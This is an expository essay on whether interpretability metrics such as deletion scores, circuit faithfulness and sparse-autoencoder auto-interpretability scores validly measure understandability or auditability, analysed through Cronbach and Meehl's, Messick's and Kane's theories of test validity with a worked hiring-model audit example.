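# Do interpretability metrics measure interpretability? Construct validity and the evidence for it

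## What interpretability metrics score, and what is claimed for them

Interpretability research aims to make artificial intelligence models intelligible to people. Most of these models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training process. A developer can read every one of those numbers and still not know why the network rejected a loan application. Researchers have built methods to explain such models. Some mark the parts of an input that mattered for a decision, others trace which components of a network carry out a task, and others describe in a short English phrase what an internal unit responds to. An interpretability metric is a procedure that returns a number, which its users read as showing how interpretable a model, a component or an explanation is.

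Published comparisons of interpretability methods often leave the reader to decide what a difference in scores means. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an automated agent for labeling units inside language models. The agent gets an "Input score" of 91.4 percent on 100 units, and an older method, SAGE, gets 78.3 percent. The agent therefore did better under one scoring procedure. This may or may not also mean that people would understand a model better with the new labels, or that an inspector would be more likely to catch a fault. Psychologists face the same difficulty with intelligence tests. They use the word "construct" for a property that no one can observe directly and that researchers infer from indicators. They judge a score's validity by how well evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of it.

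### Understandability and auditability

Researchers dispute what "interpretability" means, but the word covers at least two constructs. One is understandability, the extent to which a stated group of people can come to understand a model well enough for a stated task. The group might be loan officers who must tell applicants what to change, or physicians who must know when to overrule a diagnosis. A claim of understandability that names neither the people nor the task is incomplete, because an explanation that helps an engineer who has a week to study it may be useless to a physician at a patient's bedside.

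Auditability is how far an auditor with stated access, tools and time can establish the facts that matter about a model, such as whether a hiring model relies on a stand-in for race, or whether a language model behaves differently when a certain phrase appears. A person can be able to predict a model's usual outputs without being able to audit it, and vice versa. A physician who has learned how a diagnostic model usually reasons could predict its output on ordinary patients and still miss a flaw that affects one patient in ten thousand. An auditor could find that flaw with an automated search and have little idea how the model handles everyone else.

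Both constructs appear in the early literature, often on the same page. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a person in terms they can understand, which describes understandability. Their reason for wanting it was closer to auditability. They argued that nobody can write a complete list of tests for safety or discrimination, but that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether the reasoning is sound. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of one of the metrics described below, *language models can explain neurons in language models*, also stated an auditor's goal, to "detect alignment and safety problems before and after deployment".

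### How a formula came to stand in for people

Doshi-Velez and Kim also gave the field its standard classification of evaluations, which sorts them by how closely they match real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the researcher measures how well they do. Explanations written by other people are an important baseline. A human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task, so that lay people can take part and the experiment costs less. A functionally grounded evaluation has no participants and uses a formal property, such as the number of rules in a model, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

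Proxies of this kind were already common in 2017. A researcher would declare that some class of models, such as sparse linear models, was interpretable, and then present an algorithm that did well within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted this practice mainly where someone had already validated the proxy, for example in experiments on people, with exceptions for immature methods and for cases where such experiments would be unethical. They noted that a researcher who argues for a new method by showing that it gives sparser models assumes that someone has run the human experiments showing that sparsity is the right thing to count. They left open which proxies suit which applications, but sketched a way to find out, using a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. A statistical analysis of the table could then extract the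 factors that matter. They admitted that filling the table would be expensive because each cell needs an evaluation in a real application.

Deletion metrics, circuit metrics and auto-interpretability scores are all functionally grounded in this sense. They can support claims about human understanding only if separate experiments have shown that they track it.

### Deletion metrics for feature attributions

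A feature attribution assigns each part of an input a number for its relevance to the model's output. When the parts are the pixels of an image, the result is a saliency map, shown as a heat map over the picture. Different methods produce different maps for the same image and network, so researchers need grounds for preferring one. Mathematical requirements alone are not enough to choose between them. A map that gives every pixel the same relevance is useless, but it satisfies several of the axioms that theorists have proposed, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. A good map should have fidelity, or faithfulness, meaning that it agrees with the way the model works.

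Deletion metrics estimate fidelity by experiment. The researcher ranks the pixels by the relevance that the map assigns them, removes them one after another, most relevant first, and records the classifier's output after each removal. If the map is right, the output should fall fast. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarizes the fall:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_M=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(f(\mathbf{x}_M^{(0)})-f(\mathbf{x}_M^{(k)})\right)\right\rangle_{p(\mathbf{x})}$$

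Here $f$ is the probability that the classifier gives to its top class, $\mathbf{x}_M^{(0)}$ is the untouched image, $\mathbf{x}_M^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, $M$ is the order of removal, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images in the data set. For example, if the classifier labels one image "dog" with probability 0.90 and three removals lower that probability to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, the drops are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. Their sum is 1.40, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.35. Removing pixels in the order given by a second map lowers the probability only to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, so that map scores about 0.09. When the researcher removes the least relevant pixels first, a low score is better.

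A related metric, called "faithfulness", perturbs pixels one at a time instead of cumulatively. It is the Pearson correlation, across pixels, between the relevance $R_i$ that the map assigns to pixel $i$ and the change in output $\Delta_i$ when only that pixel changes. It ranges from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when one quantity rises in exact proportion to the other. A third procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), deletes the pixels that the maps mark as important from the training images, trains a new network on what is left and measures the loss of accuracy. ROAR can evaluate a method as a whole but not a single map.

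None of these formulas specifies what replaces a "removed" pixel. Tomsett and colleagues used two versions, one with the average color of the data set and one with a random color. The formulas also don't measure whether a viewer understands the map. A map can order the pixels perfectly even if the person looking at it can't understand the pattern, so a high AOPC bears directly on faithfulness, but connecting it to understandability takes a further argument.

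### Circuit faithfulness and interchange interventions

Saliency maps concern the input, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal workings, looking for the components that do a given job. A circuit is a subset of those components, and the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out one task. A much-studied task is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) defines a circuit's faithfulness as how well it captures the performance of the entire model. Researchers measure this by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking how much of the behavior remains. Disabling a component, or ablating it, usually means overwriting its activations, the numbers it computes while the network processes an input. In activation patching,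 the replacement values come from a run on a different, "counterfactual" input, such as the same sentence with other names.

The benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, scores a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ as

$$f(\mathcal{C},\mathcal{N};m)=\frac{m(\mathcal{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the gap between the network's internal scores for two answers, the one that is correct for the original input and the one that is correct for the counterfactual, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. If the gap is 4.0 for the full network, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 2.8 divided by 3.5, or 0.80. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and a value of 1 means that it reproduces the full network's gap.

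Larger circuits tend to recover more, so Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and report two summaries. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that outperforms the full network, with $f$ at 1.2, improves CPR but worsens CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model do well and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behavior, including unwanted behavior. Auditors would normally care about explaining the whole algorithm.

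Interchange interventions test a claim about what a component represents, whereas faithfulness shows where a computation happens. Suppose a researcher believes that a component of a language model holds the carried digit in addition. The model computes 13 + 25, which has no carry, and the researcher overwrites the component with its value from 17 + 25, which carries a one. If the belief is correct, the model should now answer 48 instead of 38. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model's answer matches the prediction, so 170 matches in 200 swaps give 0.85. Researchers present a high value as evidence that the variable ("the carried digit") faithfully summarizes what the component does.

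### Sparse autoencoders and auto-interpretability scores

Many recent scores grade the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers attach to one layer of a larger model. A single unit of the larger model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. The SAE has a very large set of its own units, called features, and learns to represent the layer's activations with a few active features and rebuild the activations from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective as the average of $\lVert h-D(z)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations $h$ from the features $z$, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. One SAE studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo,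 Mallen and colleagues, 2024) has about 131,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at a time. Neither term of the objective refers to concepts or people, and the features have no names after training.

Naming features by hand would take too long, so language models do it. Paulo and colleagues showed a model 40 short texts on which a feature was active, with the active words marked, and had it write an explanation. A second model then used the explanation to predict the feature's activity on other texts, and the explanation's auto-interpretability score measured how well it did. The scheme, which has three main versions, goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and score the explanations.

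In simulation, the scoring model reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the feature is active at each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and judges whether the feature is active in each. In fuzzing, certain words in the passages are marked, only some of which are truly active, and the model judges whether the marks are correct. Detection and fuzzing are classification tasks, usually scored by accuracy. Guessing gives an expected accuracy of 0.5 when the two kinds of item are equally common.

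A July 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explaining model describes this feature as "the word 'stop'", and the scoring model applies that description to six invented snippets.

| Snippet | Does the feature fire? | Scorer's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| please don't stop the music | yes | yes | right |
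| she won't stop calling me | yes | yes | right |
| they don't stop for lunch | yes | yes | right |
| the bus stop was empty | no | yes | wrong |
| a recipe for lentil soup | no | no | right |
| interest rates rose in March | no | no | right |

The detection score is 5 out of 6, or 0.83. The explanation is too broad, but only the bus stop snippet shows this. If that snippet had been another sentence about soup, the same explanation would have scored 1.00. An explanation that is too narrow, "'stop' after 'don't'", also scores 0.83, because it correctly excludes the bus stop but wrongly excludes "she won't stop calling me". The simulation example uses the first and fourth snippets together and counts each word as a token. The feature is active on one word out of ten, the scorer predicts equal activity on two, and the correlation is 0.67.

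Scores on real features vary as one would hope. Paulo and colleagues give an example in which the explanation "feminine pronouns and nouns for women" scores 0.95 for detection and 0.88 for fuzzing. The explanation of another feature, "nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts", scores 0.68 and 0.56.

The arithmetic differs from one research team to the next. EleutherAI used 50 active and 20 inactive passages per feature and reported balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two groups so that the larger one does not dominate. SAEBench, a widely used benchmark, takes plain accuracy over 14 passages, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). The "InterpScore" in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) rests on four active and four inactive passages per feature. With $r^+$ for the share of active passages that the explanation matches and $r^-$ for the share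 of inactive ones that it correctly rejects, each feature scores

$$I=\frac{2r^+r^-}{r^++r^-}$$

This is the harmonic mean, and the published figure is its average over 1,000 features, multiplied by 100. A vague explanation that fits all four active passages but also three of the four inactive ones scores 0.63 by plain accuracy and 0.40 by this formula. An interpretability score of 0.90 can therefore refer to different quantities in two papers.

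All of these versions test whether an explanation predicts when a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues proposed a separate "intervention score" to test whether the explanation also predicts how the feature affects the model's output. They strengthen or suppress the feature while the model writes, then measure how much more easily a second model can guess the explanation from the altered text.

### Forward simulation and ratings

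Other metrics put people back into the measurement. In forward simulation, participants study an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. They must predict what the model will do, mistakes included, and not what the right answer is. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this test among their human-grounded evaluations, together with a counterfactual version in which participants say what would have to change in the input for the output to change. Barez and colleagues write the score, which they call explanation utility, as a difference:

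$$U=p_{1}-p_{0}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that a participant who has the explanation predicts the output correctly, and $p_0$ is the same probability for a participant who has none. If participants predict 80 percent of outputs correctly with explanations and 71 percent without, the utility is 0.09. Subtracting $p_0$ removes the accuracy that participants can reach without an explanation. If a model approves nine loan applications in ten, for example, anyone can predict its output with 90 percent accuracy by always guessing "approved". Of the metrics in common use, this one comes closest to measuring understandability directly, although only for the participants, inputs and explanations in the experiment. Barez and colleagues define a related metric, debugging utility, as how much explanations change the share of model errors that people fix. This is closer to what an auditor does,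 though finding an unreported error is harder than fixing a known one.

Ratings are easier to collect. Participants either pick the better of two explanations (forced choice) or grade each explanation by itself (scaled rating). Paulo and colleagues had people compare feature explanations with passages of text on a four-point scale, where 1 meant that the explanation had nothing to do with the text and 4 that it described the active words. They averaged each feature's grades over at least five passages. Other questionnaires ask whether an explanation was satisfying or whether the participant now understands the model. In each case, the researcher observes an opinion. Raters can check a description against the text in front of them, but they have nothing comparable to check their own sense of understanding against.

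### What researchers conclude from the scores

Researchers currently rely most on auto-interpretability scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) describe them as the main way to assess how interpretable SAE features are, and they are also used to compare SAE designs. Researchers often take the score as settling whether features are interpretable. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) treats its SAE's features as interpretable because their median detection and fuzzing accuracies are 0.75 and 0.76, similar to earlier reported values. This infers a property of the features from a language model's success at sorting passages, and the comparison with earlier values supports the inference only if the features in the earlier work were interpretable.

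*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. It counts a feature as interpretable if a scorer, shown four genuine examples of the feature's activity and one intruder, identifies the intruder with an accuracy of at least 0.5. This threshold is a strict guard against luck, since a scorer that guesses has a one in five chance of finding each intruder and less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching the threshold. A weaker statistical test on the same data passes 61 of 141 features. Neither threshold is based on observing when a biologist begins to understand what a feature represents.

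Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) go further, stating that their benchmark, *CE-Bench*, "reliably measures the interpretability of sparse autoencoders". This treats interpretability as a property of the autoencoder, with no mention of a reader or a purpose. OpenAI was more careful about its explanation scores in its announcement. More than 1,000 GPT-2 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanations accounted for most of what the neurons did on the texts that activated them most. It warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar text, and that the techniques had a long way to go before they could reveal dishonesty in a model.

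## How Messick and Kane would judge an interpretability score

OpenAI's warning was about the gap between a score and the conclusions people draw from it. Psychologists and educational testers have argued about that gap for more than seventy years, and their theory of validity sets out what someone must show before treating a score as a measure of a construct. They developed the theory for tests that people take, but it applies more widely. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) uses "score" for any summary of consistent performance, and includes scores that describe attributes of objects and institutions. The average detection score of a sparse autoencoder's labels fits that definition.

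### Constructs and the nomological network

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a psychological test, and distinguished four kinds of validation. A predictive study correlates test scores with a later outcome, and a concurrent study correlates them with something measured at about the same time, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. A content study shows that the questions fairly sample a defined body of material. The fourth kind, construct validation, was new. Two committee members explained it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which held that researchers need it whenever they have no outcome or body of material that they accept as an adequate definition of the quality they want to measure. Interpretability researchers are in this position because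 they have no agreed list of models' interpretability against which to check a new metric.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. This figure and a description of the study are enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, further facts are needed, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Scores on X also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. The first two correlations fit anxiety, and the near-absence of a correlation with career goals counts against ambition. An auto-interpretability score is like the original correlation with sweating. It is enough to show how well one language model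 sorts certain passages using certain labels, but calling the features "interpretable" is a further claim that needs further facts.

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that tie a construct to observations and to other constructs. At least some of the laws must concern things people can observe. For the understandability of feature labels, one law might be that people predict a model's outputs better after reading high-scoring labels than after reading low-scoring ones. Another might be that a deliberately wrong label scores low. Each law is a prediction that can fail, and if these predictions keep failing, a researcher can't keep claiming that the score reflects the construct.

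The people who use a construct also have to agree on its network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean physical assault and another includes suppressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Interpretability researchers can disagree in the same way, since evidence that a metric tracks understandability need not persuade someone who cares about auditability, or vice versa.

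One of their cases resembles auto-interpretability scoring. Psychologists had measured "empathy" by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on several traits of the judge that affected how the judge saw anyone, so the scores were not evidence that the judge could read particular people. In auto-interpretability scoring, the judge is the scoring model, and how it reads labels in general affects every score it produces.

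Validation is still possible without an agreed standard. Cronbach and Meehl described how people can come to trust a measure more than the standard they first judged it by. Early users trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. The readings then turned out to be more consistent than touch, melting points varied little on the thermometer, and physicists eventually explained the link between heat and the expansion of mercury. Similarly, psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers, and later trusted it over the teachers. Interpretability researchers could likewise start from fallible human ratings of explanations. To prefer the automatic score afterward, they would need to find regularities, like the stable melting points, that the score reveals and the ratings do not.

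They also wanted validity to be reported as a degree, and showed how to put rough bounds on it. If a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in scores (0.40 squared) is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, then tentatively at least 36 percent is relevant. The relevant share therefore seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent. A researcher could run the same calculation on label scores, using the frequency of the feature's words as the irrelevant variable and people's success at predicting the model as the relevant one.

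### One judgment about meaning and use

Testers who followed the committee's scheme came to treat content, criterion and construct validity as separate kinds that could stand in for one another. Messick considered this view fragmented. In a 1989 handbook chapter, he had defined validity as one overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on scores. The judgment is about what the scores mean, not the test by itself, so the same test can support one interpretation but not another.

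Messick named two threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when an assessment leaves out part of the construct. Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores don't measure what a feature does to the model's output or whether a person learns anything from its label, so they underrepresent auditability and understandability.

The second threat is construct-irrelevant variance, which occurs when something other than the construct raises or lowers scores. A student who knows the subject but reads poorly gets too low a mark on a wordy exam, and a student who has already seen the passage on a reading test gets too high a mark. Similarly, an accurate label for a feature about protein folding may score low because the scoring model knows little biology, and an overly broad label, like the one for "stop", may score high because the inactive passages include no near misses.

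Whether a source of variation is irrelevant depends on the construct. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas may contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but be a proper part of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Similarly, plain wording is part of a feature label's understandability, but if a faithful label loses points only because its wording is clumsy, the score is a worse measure of faithfulness.

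Messick distinguished six aspects of construct validity to check that an argument for a score was complete. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, lists five sources of evidence that largely match these aspects.

| Aspect in Messick's scheme | What the tester examines | Question about a detection score for feature labels | Nearest source in the 2014 *Standards* |
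|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and coverage of the tasks | Do the sampled features and passages include the kinds an auditor will meet? | Test content |
| Substantive | Whether test takers use the processes that the theory assumes | Does the scoring model apply the label, or does it pick up other clues? | Response processes |
| Structural | Fit between the scoring rule and the structure of the construct | Is an average the right summary if one bad label can mislead an audit? | Internal structure |
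| Generalizability | Whether scores keep their meaning across groups, settings and tasks | Do the labels score the same on other texts and with another scoring model? | No separate source; the *Standards* discuss reliability in its own chapter |
| External | Relations with other measures | Do scores rise with people's success at using the labels, and not merely with word frequency? | Relations to other variables |
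| Consequential | Effects of interpreting and using the scores | Do auditors who trust the scores catch more faults or fewer? | Consequences of testing |

Messick did not require all six kinds of evidence every time. A tester who can't get one kind may rely more on the others, as long as the tester can defend the omission and the overall argument is still compelling. Using a score for a practical purpose takes more evidence than interpreting it, because the tester also has to show that the score is relevant to that purpose and that its benefits in that setting justify its drawbacks. Messick also thought the name of a construct needs scrutiny, because names such as "intelligence" and "competence" carry value judgments that the measurements may not support. "Interpretability score" carries one too, since few people would object to a model with a high one. If the score were called "passage-sorting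 accuracy", most readers would ask why it matters.

### The interpretive argument

A tester who accepted all this in the late 1980s still had no way to decide which study to run next. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Michael Kane (1990) counted 25 standards on validity in the 1985 edition of the *Standards*. Sixteen covered how to produce or report comparisons of scores with some outcome, three concerned construct evidence and two concerned content. They gave little guidance on which kind of evidence a particular claim required. Kane compared the situation to an old joke in which a pilot tells the passengers that they are making excellent time thanks to a strong tailwind, but are lost because a storm has knocked out the radio and compass.

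Kane saw two dangers in the lack of direction. Testers would choose evidence for its convenience, in the worst case treating one easy study as a full answer. And since endless studies could bear on validity, no one could tell how much progress a given set of them represented. Kane's remedy was to write the interpretation down as an argument that states every inference and assumption between the score and the final statement or decision. Kane called this the interpretive argument, and later the interpretation/use argument. A second argument, the validity argument, evaluates how plausible the first is. Kane advised testers to focus on the assumptions that look most doubtful at the outset.

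Kane worked the idea out on a test that assigns college students to a mathematics course. Suppose that the choice is between remedial algebra and calculus. In the terms of Kane's later work, five inferences lead from a student's answers to the choice of course:

- Scoring: a grader applies a key to the answers and arrives at a score of, say, 34 out of 40.
- Generalization: the student would do about as well on other questions of the same kind, on another day and with another grader.
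- Extrapolation: the student can also use algebra outside the test, in the middle of a calculus problem.
- Theory-based explanation: the student does well because of a command of algebraic skills, and not because of a knack for multiple-choice questions.
- Decision: the college should put students with this score into calculus, since they will do better there than in remedial algebra.

A college could be right about the first four and wrong about the last. If its remedial course is poor, for example, weak students may gain nothing from it, even if the test identifies them accurately.

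### The argument for a score of 0.90

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The model's developer has trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on it and reports that the labels of 1,000 randomly chosen features have an average detection score of 0.90. An auditor has to find out whether the model relies on a stand-in for race. She looks up the features that are active on a set of applications, reads their labels, sees nothing about surnames or neighborhoods, and reports that she found no such reliance. She has acted on the claim "these SAE features score 0.90, so auditors can rely on their labels". Getting from the score to that conclusion takes all five inferences. In the table, a warrant is the general rule that justifies an inference.

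| Step | Conclusion | Warrant | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The labels scored 0.90 on average | A scoring model that reads an accurate label sorts passages correctly | The scoring model relies on the label, and the inactive passages include near misses | Wrong or empty labels score almost as high |
| Generalization | The labels would score about 0.90 on other features and passages and with another scoring model | A large random sample resembles the whole from which it comes | The team's arbitrary choices, such as the scoring model and the text collection, hardly affect the result | Another equally capable scoring model gives the same labels 0.75 |
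| Extrapolation | The labels tell a human auditor when the features fire on real job applications | An auditor uses a label in much the same way as the scoring model does | Auditors understand the labels as the scoring model does, and applications resemble the test passages | Auditors with the labels predict the features' activity on applications no better than auditors without them |
| Theory-based explanation | Each feature represents the concept in its label, and the screening model uses that concept | Features of a well-trained SAE correspond to parts of the model's computation | The concept itself makes the feature fire, not something that usually accompanies it, and the feature affects the output | Suppressing the feature labeled "home address" does not change how the model responds to addresses |
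| Decision | Auditors can rely on the labels | Reading labels catches more faults than other uses of the same time, at an acceptable cost | The labels cover the concepts that matter, and errors are rare where they would do harm | Auditors who rely on labels miss a planted fault that a simple comparison of matched applications exposes |

Averaging the labels' scores in the scoring step can hide bad labels. If 800 of the 1,000 labels score 1.00 and the other 200 score 0.50, no better than guessing, the average is still 0.90, and the auditor can't tell from it which labels are the bad ones. Good labels for other features don't help an auditor who needs the label of one particular feature. Messick similarly criticized Kane's placement example because Kane had not asked whether a total score should let a student's strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others.

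Each feature's own score is of limited help to the auditor because it is based on so few passages. On SAEBench's 14 passages, a label that gets 13 right scores 0.93, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.66 to almost 1.00. The average over 1,000 features is far more precise, but the auditor's conclusion depends on single labels.

The table also contains an assumption on which the score has no bearing, namely that the labels would reveal a stand-in for race if the model relied on one. The auditor concluded that there was no such reliance, but the score of 0.90 covers only the labels that exist. Even with a perfect score, the SAE could have failed to capture the stand-in as a feature, or could have spread it over 30 features with harmless labels such as "street names" and "sports clubs". Testing the assumption requires a different kind of study, in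 which someone knows that the reliance is there and checks whether auditors find it.

### Why strong steps cannot compensate for weak ones

In a 2013 article quoted in Reynolds's *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026), Kane wrote that "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link" and that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. This is because the auditor's conclusion follows only if all five steps hold, and the probability that they all hold cannot be higher than the probability of the least probable step.

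Probabilities make this concrete, although Kane did not use them here. If the first four steps each have a probability of 0.95, the decision step has a probability of 0.30, and the steps are independent, the whole argument has a probability of 0.95⁴ × 0.30, or about 0.24. Raising each of the first four steps to 0.99 increases the total to 0.29, while raising only the decision step to 0.60 increases it to 0.49. Without independence the totals would change, but they could not exceed 0.30 while the decision step stays at 0.30.

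Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use Kane's comparison of an inference to a bridge, where one failing span can be enough to bring down the whole. They advise researchers to look for the weakest points first, but researchers have a practical incentive to test whatever is easiest. A team can test generalization by rerunning a scoring model overnight with new passages and random seeds, whereas testing the decision step means recruiting auditors and giving them a model with a known fault. Kane reported a similar imbalance in educational testing, where researchers gave far more attention to reliability, the consistency of scores, than to validity. One reason measurement theorists had offered was that reliability can be calculated from the test data alone.

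If a link is weak, the inference from the score of 0.90 to the conclusion fails, but the conclusion may still be true. Auditors may be able to rely on the labels for reasons unrelated to the score, and someone may show this directly.

A more modest claim also needs less evidence. A developer who reports only that one method's labels scored higher than another's needs to justify the scoring step and perhaps some generalization. Anyone who draws a conclusion about understanding or safety needs to justify the other three steps as well.

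### Whether the attribute has to exist

Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychometrician, and two colleagues objected to this approach in 2004. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test, just as responding to heat is a fact about a thermometer, and does not depend on anyone's argument. An argument may be coherent and well supported by the evidence of its day and still concern an attribute that does not exist.

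It is easier to see how Borsboom's condition could hold for a single label than for an entire model. A label describes which inputs a feature responds to, and greater accuracy in that description plausibly causes the scoring model to sort more passages correctly. But if a model's interpretability varies with the reader and the task, as the definition of understandability implies, then the model by itself may have no single quantity of interpretability that could cause a score.

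Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that the two accounts are complementary, because Borsboom's describes what it is for a score to measure something and Kane's describes how people can justify what they infer from it. The reply is convincing about method, since anyone who wants to know whether Borsboom's causal relation holds must still collect evidence and reason from it. But it also accepts Borsboom's account of what measurement is. A researcher who says that a score "measures interpretability" is therefore claiming that interpretability exists, and has taken on the theory-based step. Claiming only that the score predicts how many faults auditors will find avoids that step and leaves open whether interpretability exists.

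Freiesleben made a related criticism within AI evaluation in 2026, arguing that chains of inferences are not enough to say what a term like "reasoning" means, and that researchers should place such capabilities in nomological networks, as Cronbach and Meehl proposed. Reynolds accepts that attributing a capability requires such support, and uses Kane's framework for the narrower job of checking the steps between one set of observations and another. Interpretability claims need the same support, because the table can help an auditor find a missing step in their reasoning but doesn't define "understand".

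### Whether consequences belong to validity

Testers have disagreed for decades about Messick's decision to include social consequences in validity. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that "validity" has covered two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for how people use it, and that this confusion has held back theory and practice. For example, a bathroom scale can correctly weigh someone who then follows a harmful diet, and it would be odd to call the reading less valid because of the diet. The 2014 *Standards*, by contrast, define validity by the interpretation of scores for proposed uses, and in *Evaluating test validity*, Shepard (2016) reads this definition as joining interpretation and use in one idea.

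Messick had already answered the charge that including consequences overburdens the concept of validity. He replied that values had always been part of what scores mean and why people collect them, and that a unified theory only makes them explicit. He also held that bad consequences count against validity only when they arise from a flaw in the measurement, such as construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. Other bad consequences are matters of social policy.

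Suppose that after the hiring audit, the screening model rejects qualified Black applicants. If the auditor cleared the model because the detection score left out how features affect the output, the harm came from construct underrepresentation and calls the score's validity into question. If the labels were accurate and she saw the stand-in for race, but the employer used the model anyway, the harm does not count against the score's validity.

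In practice, the two camps would ask for much of the same work. Cizek would take the decision step out of the validity argument, but in the title of his article he still calls on testers to defend the use of scores. The dispute has more effect on who does the work. If validity covers only meaning, a developer can call a metric valid and leave the defense of its use to a customer who lacks the data, but if it also covers use, the developer becomes responsible for applications that no one has thought of yet. The unified view is better suited to claims like the auditor's, which include the use of the score.

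### Validity theory in the evaluation of AI models

Computer scientists came to this literature late. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach explained the social scientists' approach to measurement to them in 2021. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists the two among several scholars who have criticized computer scientists for rarely defining their concepts or validating their measures. The criticism was mainly about benchmarks, which pair a set of test problems with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Branford and Kraft report that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and nearly half had no argument or evidence for their validity.

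Wallach and colleagues later distinguished four levels that such papers tend to conflate, as Branford and Kraft describe. A background concept is the loose collection of meanings people attach to a word. A systematized concept is the explicit definition researchers choose for a purpose. The instrument is the procedure that applies the definition, and the measurements are its results. For the labels in the audit, the background concept is "interpretability", and the systematized concept might be "how accurately a trained auditor who reads the label can say when the feature will fire on a job application". The instrument is a detection test, and the measurement is 0.90. When a paper doesn't state its systematized concept, nobody can check whether the test suits it.

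Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure the concepts they are named after. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank the models similarly (convergent evidence), and benchmarks that measure different concepts should agree less (discriminant evidence). Safety benchmarks that shared a concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. In some cases a shared answer format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

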